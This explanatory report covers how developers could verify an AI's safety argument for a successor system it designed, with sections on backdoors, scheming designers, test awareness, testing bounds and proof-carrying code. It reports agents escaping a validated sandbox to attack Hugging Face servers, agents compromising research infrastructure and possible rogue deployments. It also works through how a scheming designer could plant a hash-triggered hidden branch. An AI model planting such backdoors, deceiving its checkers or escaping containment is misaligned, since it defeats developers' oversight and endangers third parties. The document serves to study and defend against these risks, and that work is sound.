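# How to check an AI's claim that the successor it designed is safe

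## What does it mean for an AI to vouch for a successor it designed?

AI companies now use their systems to help build the next ones. If the trend continues, an AI may one day give its company a complete design for a new system and an argument that it is safe to run. The AI would then be vouching for its successor, and the company would have to decide whether to accept the argument. The *designer* is the AI system that proposes the new system and argues for its safety. The *successor* is the proposed system. It is usually more capable than the designer, since that is the usual reason for building it.

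*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of an AI designing its successor to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, described the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet." On all public evidence, no AI system had designed a successor alone as of early December 2026.

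The prospect is worrying because the successor may design the next system. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. A flaw that developers miss in one argument could then affect every later system and every later argument.

### What a designer can author

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called *weights*, which determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Developers write the code, gather the training data and choose the training process that produces the weights, but they don't write the weights by hand.

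The weights start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the program sets the model tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The score may come from people, an automatic test or another model. When training ends, separate software loads the weights and runs the model for its users.

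A designer could write nearly everything on this list: the training code, the software that runs the finished model, artificial training text, the scoring rules and the schedule. It would normally shape the weights only through these, so even the designer would have no blueprint of how the successor behaves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers build to precise specifications and understand how the components behave, whereas an AI system's capabilities are "discovered after training". A designer's claim about its successor's behaviour is therefore a prediction.

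### How much of the work AI does now

AI authorship has gone furthest in code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, measures AI's role more directly than lines of code, which show little about who is doing the designing. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate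 Claude evaluator graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached full autonomy. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervises. Because Claude did the grading, the 26% figure is itself a small example of an AI reporting on AI work.

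OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead measures how often agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October, without human help, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models account for only part of the rise, and how much is unknown. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

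OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But the agents' role is growing. Staff interviewed for OpenAI's November report credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind one flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reported that the same staff still criticised the agents' research judgement.

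The closest outside look at any one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other calculation methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and found that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact training tasks independently. Outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

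Salvaggio objects that such benchmarks contain only questions with automatically checkable answers, and that success on them does not necessarily carry over to open-ended research. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could build the scaffolding for an experiment, but they did not take in feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. This is compatible with Anthropic's own report that large gaps persist in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. For now, then, AI writes many of the parts of a successor but is not its designer in the full sense, because people still decide what the parts are for.

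### Claims and arguments

A *safety claim* is a statement that the successor will not do a specified harmful thing in a specified setting. "The successor is safe" does not qualify, because it specifies neither the harm nor the setting, so a checker has nothing definite to refute. A *safety argument* is the reasoning and evidence the designer offers for a claim. Engineers call a safety argument in structured written form a *safety case*. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed a set of hacking tests. The argument must then include reasons to believe that the model failed because it lacks the ability, and not because of, for instance, clumsy prompting.

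A claim can be true even if the argument for it is bad. METR (2026) found an example when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Part of its evidence was a staff survey, but METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone. It agreed because of new evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

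That way out works only if people have already used and tested the system. Before anyone has run a successor, its developers have little to go on besides the designer's argument, and if the argument has a hole, they can't tell whether the claim is true.

### One successor, three claims

Suppose a designer gives its developers a successor, consisting of training code, data, a record of the training process, the finished weights, and the software that will run them. The designer also makes three claims.

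The *code claim* is that the software that runs the successor never writes outside a permitted area P, such as a fixed list of folders and memory regions. Developers can state this exactly: for every input the software might receive, every write it performs is to a location in P. There are too many inputs to test one by one, but the program is a finite text in a language with fixed rules, so reasoning about the text can cover all inputs at once. The boundary matters in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

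The *training claim* is that the data and the training process put nothing hidden into the successor. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Checking the claim requires establishing whether the delivered data and code really produced these weights, which developers could try to do by repeating the training at roughly the original cost. It also requires establishing whether anything in the data would plant a concealed behaviour. This is harder, because nobody can read trillions of words or reliably trace a given passage to its effect on the weights. Testing the finished model does not settle the question either, because there are too many possible triggers to try. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^47 possible triggers ten pieces long.

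The *conduct claim* is that the successor will not deceive its operators. This claim is hard even to state precisely. Deceiving someone roughly means causing them to believe something the deceiver takes to be false, so the claim depends on what the successor internally treats as true and what it is trying to achieve. No one has an agreed way to define these in terms of the successor's weights, or to read them off the weights. The claim also covers situations that nobody has listed, since operators will use the successor in ways they have not yet thought of. Good behaviour under test is weak evidence, because a deceptive system that recognised the test would also behave well.

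Checking gets harder at each level because the property is harder to define, the object being checked is harder to read, and the range of situations is harder to bound. Passing a check at one level does not guarantee safety at the next. Software that never writes files outside its permitted area can still run a model that has a backdoor or sends an operator misleading messages. Even if nobody has tampered with the training data, a model can learn to mislead if the scoring rewards answers that merely look good.

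### Honest error and deliberate deception

The designer's argument may fail because the designer made a mistake. Capable systems do make mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them. The argument may also fail because the designer meant it to. A designer is *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and a scheming designer might want a successor that shares its goal. There is no public case of a designer doing this, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without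 human knowledge.

The two failures call for different checking. Suppose a careless designer writes an argument of 10,000 steps and gets 1% of them wrong, at random. A checker who examines n randomly chosen steps has a probability of about 1 − 0.99^n of finding at least one error, which is 95% for 300 steps. Finding none is good evidence that errors are rare in the steps nobody examined. Now suppose a scheming designer plants a single flaw. Checking 300 random steps has a 3% chance of catching it, and no chance if the designer can predict which steps will be checked and puts the flaw elsewhere. A single honest mistake would be just as hard to catch by random sampling, but nobody would have placed it where the checker was unlikely to look.

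The main methods of checking differ in how they handle honest error and deliberate deception. A *proof checker*, a program that mechanically decides whether a formal proof follows the rules, examines every step, so it catches planted gaps as well as accidental ones. The *specification*, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, can still contain either kind of fault if it is weaker than what the developers wanted. *Re-derivation*, in which a second party tries to reach or refute the conclusion without using the designer's work, works best against honest error. It also exposes deception if the second party does not share the designer's aim. In *cross-examination*, other models question the argument and a judge weighs their objections. This directs effort at the parts an author might prefer to leave unexamined, but it depends on a judge who can tell a good objection from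 a bad one.

Developers could also rely on *deference*, accepting the conclusion because they trust the designer. Evidence that the designer is honest helps rule out deception but not mistakes. A long record of correct arguments suggests that the designer rarely makes mistakes, but a schemer could build the same record while waiting for a case that mattered.

### When the checker is weaker than the author

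Ordinary review relies on the reviewer being able to do similar work. A senior engineer who reads a junior colleague's code knows what good code looks like and where beginners go wrong. When the designer is more capable than the checker, the checker, whether a person or an older and more trusted model, may not understand why a step is there, may mistake a sound but unfamiliar step for an error, and may believe a false step because it was written to convince. The designer may also be less capable than the successor it is vouching for.

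The volume of AI-written code already causes a milder version of the problem. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

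Anthropic has also used Claude-based agents to look for ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment, published in April 2026, measured how much of the gap they could close between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People could trust the 97% without following every idea behind it because they had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The code claim can be tested in this way, with a rule that people write and a machine applies. But a designer more capable than its checkers could learn to satisfy any rubric people now have for the conduct claim, even if the claim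 were false.

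## Is a safety argument easier to check than to produce?

Every method of checking a designer's safety argument assumes that checking an argument is easier than producing one, which would let a weaker checker judge a stronger designer's work. Otherwise, developers need a checker as capable as the designer, and then have to decide whether to trust that checker.

Some problems are far harder to solve than to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes a search, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) notes that if the factors are two 1,000-digit primes, checking them takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible. A completed Sudoku is also easy to check, however long it took to solve, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit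 from 1 to 9.

Mathematical proofs are also often easier to check than to produce. In October 2026, OpenAI released a model's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical objects that had obstructed the study of prime numbers for decades, do not exist. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the proof was eight pages long, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green cut it to five, and an expert could check the shorter version in a few hours.

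Checking a formal proof takes no mathematical insight, and the work depends on the proof's length, not on how many failed attempts preceded it. In November, Anthropic released Claude's proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, with 73,000 lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Lean had checked every step before any human mathematician had reviewed the work, though people still had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was the one in the paper.

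NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The P versus NP question is whether all of these problems are also quick to solve. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that most researchers expect the answer to be no, but that nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the conjecture Claude proved an algebraic analogue, and its proof leaves the original question open. Factoring may not stay hard. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report talk of AI results too dangerous to publish because they would threaten encryption. If factoring did become easy, checking the factors would still be easy, since it only takes multiplication.

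The more serious problem with these examples is selection bias. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easy in general. Whether a safety argument is easy to check depends on what it has to establish.

### One example or every case

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why safety claims are harder to settle than a Sudoku. For example, suppose a small program may write only to storage slots 0 to 99, which are the permitted area P of the code claim.

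```
slot = 0
repeat forever:
    read a whole number x
    slot = (slot + x) mod 100
    write x into slot
```

Here "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100. Now suppose a designer inserts one more line just before the write:

```
    if hash(x) == 10: slot = 100
```

A hash function scrambles its input into a number that looks random. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give a branch guarded by a hash as an example of code that is very hard to test. If the hash has 64 bits, a random x triggers the bad write about once in 18 billion billion tries. At a million tests a second, this would take about 585,000 years on average.

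An *exploit* here is an input that makes the program write outside P. "This program has an exploit" means that some input produces a forbidden write after some finite number of steps. Logicians call this an existential, or Σ₁ (sigma-one), statement. One example proves it, because anyone who has the input can run the program and see the forbidden write.

"This program has no exploit" means that for every input and every number of steps, no forbidden write occurs. This is a universal statement, or Π₁ (pi-one), so clean runs can't establish it unless they cover every possibility. All three of the designer's claims are at least roughly of this kind, because each states that something never happens. The designer has to rule out every counterexample, while a critic needs to find only one.

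Kang and Kim illustrate the difference with a breach in July 2026. Agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were doing hacking exercises in an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI's tests were genuine, but each covered only one case, so the agents could escape by finding a case that the tests had missed.

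The usual way to prove a claim about every input is to find an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step of the program. In the original program, the invariant is that the slot number lies between 0 and 99. It starts at 0, and the only line that changes it sets it to a remainder after division by 100, which is always in that range. The program writes only to that slot, so it never writes outside P, whatever numbers it reads and however long it runs. This proof fails when the hash line is added, because that line can set the slot number to 100. A checker would notice the failure without having to find an input that triggers it.

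The weaker party's best hope is that a proof of safety can be easier to check than to find. "The program is safe" is a universal claim, but "there is a proof that the program is safe" is an existential one, which the proof itself settles. The designer does the searching, and the checker examines one finite object. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes precise the common belief that discovering a program's properties is harder than checking stated ones. Developers should therefore require the designer to supply the invariant instead of looking for one themselves.

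### What Turing's theorem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim derive a similar limit for safety. For any program M, they construct a second program that simulates M without letting it write anything, then writes outside P as soon as M stops. The second program is unsafe exactly when M stops. A procedure that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore also determine which programs stop, so no such procedure exists.

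A cleverer AI cannot get around this. Suppose an AI proposes inputs that might break a program, a test harness tries each one, and the search stops at some limit. Kang and Kim prove that if no procedure can sort the programs into safe and unsafe, any such search will fail to find an exploit in infinitely many unsafe ones. A better AI finds more exploits within the same limit, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that none exists.

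The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a checker could in principle go through every state the machine can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, and real machines have billions of bits. Kang and Kim argue that the number of states is effectively infinite for anyone trying to check them all.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove that particular programs are safe, as the slot example shows. Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given formal system, so a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a program is dangerous. But developers don't need to determine whether every possible program is safe. They can refuse any program that lacks an acceptable proof and tell the designer to write a program that is easier to prove safe. Kang and Kim recommend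 this approach for building systems that contain AI agents, with the proof in place before deployment.

Refusing any design that lacks a valid proof also works against a designer that is trying to deceive. A scheming designer could choose a secret phrase and write its hash into a hidden branch of the program, which it could then trigger whenever it liked. A checker who found the branch might never recover the phrase, because building the branch is far easier than working out what triggers it. But the checker doesn't need the phrase, because the program has no valid proof and the developers can reject it. This rule will also make them reject some safe and useful designs, and it protects them only against harms they can specify.

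### The dispute over alignment work

Much of the designer's argument would have to be about alignment, meaning whether the successor pursues the goals its developers intended. Safety researchers have argued for years about whether people could check an AI's work on alignment.

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that people could not check a safety argument from a system smarter than they are in some domain. Such a system considers options people would never think of, and its outputs take effect in a world they only partly understand. He compares the checker to someone in the thirteenth century given a correct design for an air conditioner. Even with the whole design, that person could not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws nobody had discovered. Yudkowsky adds that current training methods give no general way to verify a system's inner properties,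 only its visible behaviour, and that a system which understands its situation can choose its behaviour to mislead.

The point about inner properties applies most directly to the conduct claim. The air conditioner example fits the training claim better, because reading the training data does not show how it will change the weights. Both objections are mostly irrelevant to the code claim, because people wrote the rules of the programming language and a proof has to follow from them. However, the physical machine may not always behave according to those rules.

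Wentworth attributes the difficulty of checking more to the checker's ignorance than to the designer's intelligence. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he predicts that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers overlook these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he applies the same reasoning to safety work. Clients who don't understand what they need often fail to notice that they haven't received it, so they can't get better results by trial and error.

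He extends the objection to code. If a contractor delivers a large piece of software, he argues, formally specifying what the client wanted takes at least as much work as writing the software, and a good security expert would still distrust the verifier's assumptions. This is often right for a whole application. The objection is weaker against the code claim, because "never write outside P" is short even when the software is long, but it applies fully to the conduct claim, which nobody can yet state precisely.

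Christiano answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agrees that powerful AI could well disempower humanity, but he calls the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Scientists recognise good papers they could not have written, and engineers can test a chip they could not have designed. He also expects AI systems to become useful at spotting problems in proposals well before the systems become catastrophically dangerous.

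The difference between one example and every case strengthens Christiano's side. Another person or model can look for a flaw in a safety argument, and the developer then has to judge only the objection. Experts may need months to find a weakness in a large program, but once they have an input that exploits it, anyone can confirm the weakness by running the program on that input. This helps most with the code claim, and it also helps with the training claim if someone finds a backdoor's trigger. With the conduct claim, a critic may point to a misleading answer, but the two sides may still disagree about whether it was deception or a mistake.

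Other defenders of checking point to what would follow if they were wrong. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that if judging alignment proposals is no easier than inventing them, people with good proposals will struggle to convince anyone else. A contributor to *Can an AI do our alignment homework for us?* adds that if institutions could not check human safety work even with plenty of time, a long pause in AI development would not solve the problem. Both points are fair, but the pessimistic view could be very bad news and still be true. Yudkowsky accepts much of the bad news, and writes that the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from the rest.

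Christiano's everyday evidence that checking is easy comes mostly from cases where the producer was trying to do good work and the reviewer could miss something without serious harm. A journal reviewer who catches nine errors out of ten has done a useful job, but a developer who catches nine of the ten flaws planted by a scheming designer may still run a dangerous successor. The evidence is therefore much stronger for honest work than for the work of a designer that wants to deceive.

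More recent optimism has a narrower basis. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people need only build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He argues that they can read such a system's work because it is in their own field. But he also writes that many current methods will stop working in the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing, and he calls that problem unsolved. People checking a designer more capable than they are face that same problem.

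In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both, and he would use it to help with conceptual work, which is harder to judge. By that standard, the code claim is the easiest to check, because formal methods apply to it directly. Experiments can test parts of the training claim, for example by repeating a training run on a small scale. The conduct claim depends on conceptual work, which the checker has no clear criterion for judging.

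### What testing the successor can establish

Developers could also set aside the designer's argument and test the successor. Testing is well suited to showing that a failure exists, and one clear case of the successor deceiving an operator refutes the conduct claim. A record with no failures is harder to interpret, but it has a definite statistical meaning.

Suppose the successor fails in a fraction p of situations of a certain kind. Developers draw n such situations independently at random, and it passes every test. The probability of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could be before a clean record becomes surprising, set that probability to 5%:

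(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, developers can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 series of 1,000 tests would come out clean, not that the successor has a 95% chance of being safe.

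A rate of 0.3% may still be far too high. If the successor had ten million conversations a day, it could fail in up to 30,000 of them. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, developers would need about three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If developers write ten scenarios and reword each 100 times, the 1,000 results may provide little more evidence than ten, and ten clean tests only show that the failure rate is below about 26%. If the grader detects only half of the successor's deceptions, the bound after 1,000 clean tests doubles to 0.6%.

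Most importantly, the bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. If the program with the hidden hash line passed a million tests on random numbers, a tester could correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than about three random inputs in a million. But someone who knew a triggering number could still make it fail every time, and someone who knew the trigger for a backdoor in the successor could do the same.

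Kang and Kim take the stricter view that passing any number of tests gives no assurance about the next input, because they define assurance as all-or-nothing and require a proof. This is too strict for ordinary use, because the 3/n bound is informative when the next input comes from the same source as the tests. Their view is closer to the truth when an adversary chooses the input.

It is also closer to the truth when the successor can recognise a test. Leike reports that Anthropic saw early signs of this in its models. For Claude Opus 4.5, researchers found and removed a dataset that had caused much of the problem, and the model ended up less aware of tests and less misaligned. His best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's alignment scores. That is encouraging for current models, but a scheming successor would have a reason to hide its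 awareness. Even three million clean results would then leave its failure rate in real use unknown.

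## How does proof-carrying code work, and what does an accepted proof leave open?

A formal proof can cover inputs that no test reaches, and developers can require the designer to supply one. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how to do this for ordinary software. They wanted to let people run small programs inside the core of an operating system, where one bad write can crash the whole machine. In their method, called *proof-carrying code*, each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Developers could use the same method on the code claim, with the designer supplying the program and its proof and the developers checking the proof.

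### From a safety policy to a verdict

The recipient starts by publishing a *safety policy* with three parts. The first is a *precondition*, which lists what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program, such as which memory addresses the program may write to. The second is a set of logical rules that defines the steps a proof may use. The third is a *verification-condition generator*, a tool that turns any program into a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy.

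The producer runs the generator on the program, finds a proof of the resulting statement, and sends the program and the proof together. The recipient runs the generator again on the program it received, rather than relying on the producer's copy of the statement. A proof checker then tests whether the proof follows the rules and proves exactly the statement the recipient generated. If it does, the recipient can run the program at full speed. Otherwise, it rejects the program.

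The generator works backwards from the end of the program. For each instruction, it computes what must be true before the instruction runs for execution from that point on to be safe. A write to memory adds the condition that the address is writable. When an instruction changes a variable, the generator replaces that variable with its new value in the conditions computed so far. A branch produces one set of conditions for each path.

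### A loop that writes to an array

Suppose the designer submits a program that sets every entry of an array A to zero. The array has n entries, numbered 0 to n − 1, and they make up the whole permitted area P.

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    A[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

Let W(j) mean that the program may write to A[j]. The precondition is that n is a whole number, n ≥ 0, and W(j) holds for every whole number j with 0 ≤ j < n.

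Without the loop, the generator could work back from the last line to the first in one pass. But n could be any size, so nobody knows in advance how many times the loop will run. The producer therefore has to supply an invariant, as in the slot example. Here it is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, which lets the generator treat one round of the loop as a separate short program.

At the end of a round, the invariant must hold, so the generator starts from 0 ≤ i ≤ n. Moving back over the line `i = i + 1` replaces i with i + 1, which gives 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n. Moving back over the write adds W(i). The program enters a round only if i < n, and the invariant held when the round began. The producer therefore has to prove two conditions:

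Start: n ≥ 0 implies 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n

Round: (0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n) implies (W(i) and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n)

The start condition is immediate. For the round condition, the precondition gives W(i) from 0 ≤ i and i < n. Because i and n are whole numbers, i < n means i + 1 ≤ n, and 0 ≤ i means 0 ≤ i + 1. This short argument holds for an array of any length.

Suppose the designer writes `while i <= n`, a common slip that makes the program write one entry too many. The round condition then has to hold when i = n, but the precondition does not imply W(n), so the proof fails. The looser invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n + 1 would fix the part about i + 1, but W(n) still would not follow. No invariant can help, because the program does write outside P.

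### Why the producer can be dishonest

The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why. If someone alters the program after writing the proof, the generator will usually produce a different statement, which the old proof doesn't prove. If someone alters the proof, it will usually become invalid or prove something else. If someone alters both and the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee contrast this with a digital signature, which shows only where a program came from. A producer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one, so a recipient who relies on signatures has to trust the producer.

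Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, short programs that examine data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their prototype found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help, and the recipient checked it in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of code, short enough that a sceptical recipient could write their own. The filters also ran about ten times as fast as filters in a standard system that checked each step during execution.

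None of the four filters had a loop. The researchers had to write the loop invariant by hand for a 39-instruction routine that did have one, and they called this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. A producer who can't find a proof can add a line that checks an address just before the program writes to it and stops the program if the address is forbidden. The check slows the program but makes it much easier to prove safe. This makes it more practical to refuse every program without a proof.

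The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean. Here it includes the policy, the generator, the checker and the machine. It excludes the designer and any software that searched for the proof. It also excludes the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, because the proof is about those instructions.

Later work has tried to reduce the amount of code that people must trust. Weng and Felty, in *An Implementation of a Verification Condition Generator for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, describe a version designed to minimise it. Researchers have also used a proof checker to prove a generator correct, so that people no longer have to trust the generator.

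### From small programs to AI systems

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed proof-carrying code as the basis for controlling AI systems more capable than people. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, so people can check a proof without knowing whether the AI that wrote it is aligned. They also want to build the checking into hardware. Data-centre chips would run only programs that came with an acceptable proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would have similar checks. Someone who used an AI to design a virus would face a barrier at every stage, from running the AI to manufacturing the DNA.

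They divide the work into four tasks: finding the algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of the work, but people would control the specification, with AI helping them notice what they had left out. This division suits a designer that people do not trust, because people decide what the designer has to prove.

The plan has a large gap, however. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed programs of this kind would not be neural networks, which include today's language models, because the networks' inner workings look too messy to verify. AI would have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. On public evidence, nobody has done this for a leading language model. If the successor is a trained network, their argument covers the software around it but leaves open what people can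 prove about the network itself.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. A guaranteed safe AI system needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

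Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a drug. The world model predicts the level of the drug in the blood from the dose and the patient's weight. The specification is that this level never exceeds a limit. The verifier has to show that the AI's doses keep the level within the limit for every patient the model covers. Because patients vary in ways nobody can predict exactly, the guarantee might be an upper bound on the probability of an overdose. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such bounds as well as absolute proofs.

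They argue that testing alone cannot support high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

In the bridge comparison, engineers can predict the load on a beam because they have a good theory of steel. The world model in the array example is also manageable because it only has to describe how a processor carries out a few instructions. A world model for the conduct claim would have to describe what operators believe and how the successor's messages change those beliefs. Even "never harm a person" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite proposals for both but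 acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general. The framework specifies what developers would have to supply, but nobody has yet supplied it for a general-purpose AI.

### What AI provers can do now

For decades, writing proofs took so much work that the method was limited to small or unusually important programs. AI has changed this because an unreliable prover can still be useful. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up a bad proof, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

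By September 2026, Claude could work at a larger scale than any human team. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, applied the same ability to security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for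 crashes. The team restated what each test checks as a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq, checked them.

The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. The project took a few weeks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts its output at a billion lines of Rocq, which would take more than 31 years to read at one line a second. People can still use the result without reading it all, because the kernel checks the proof.

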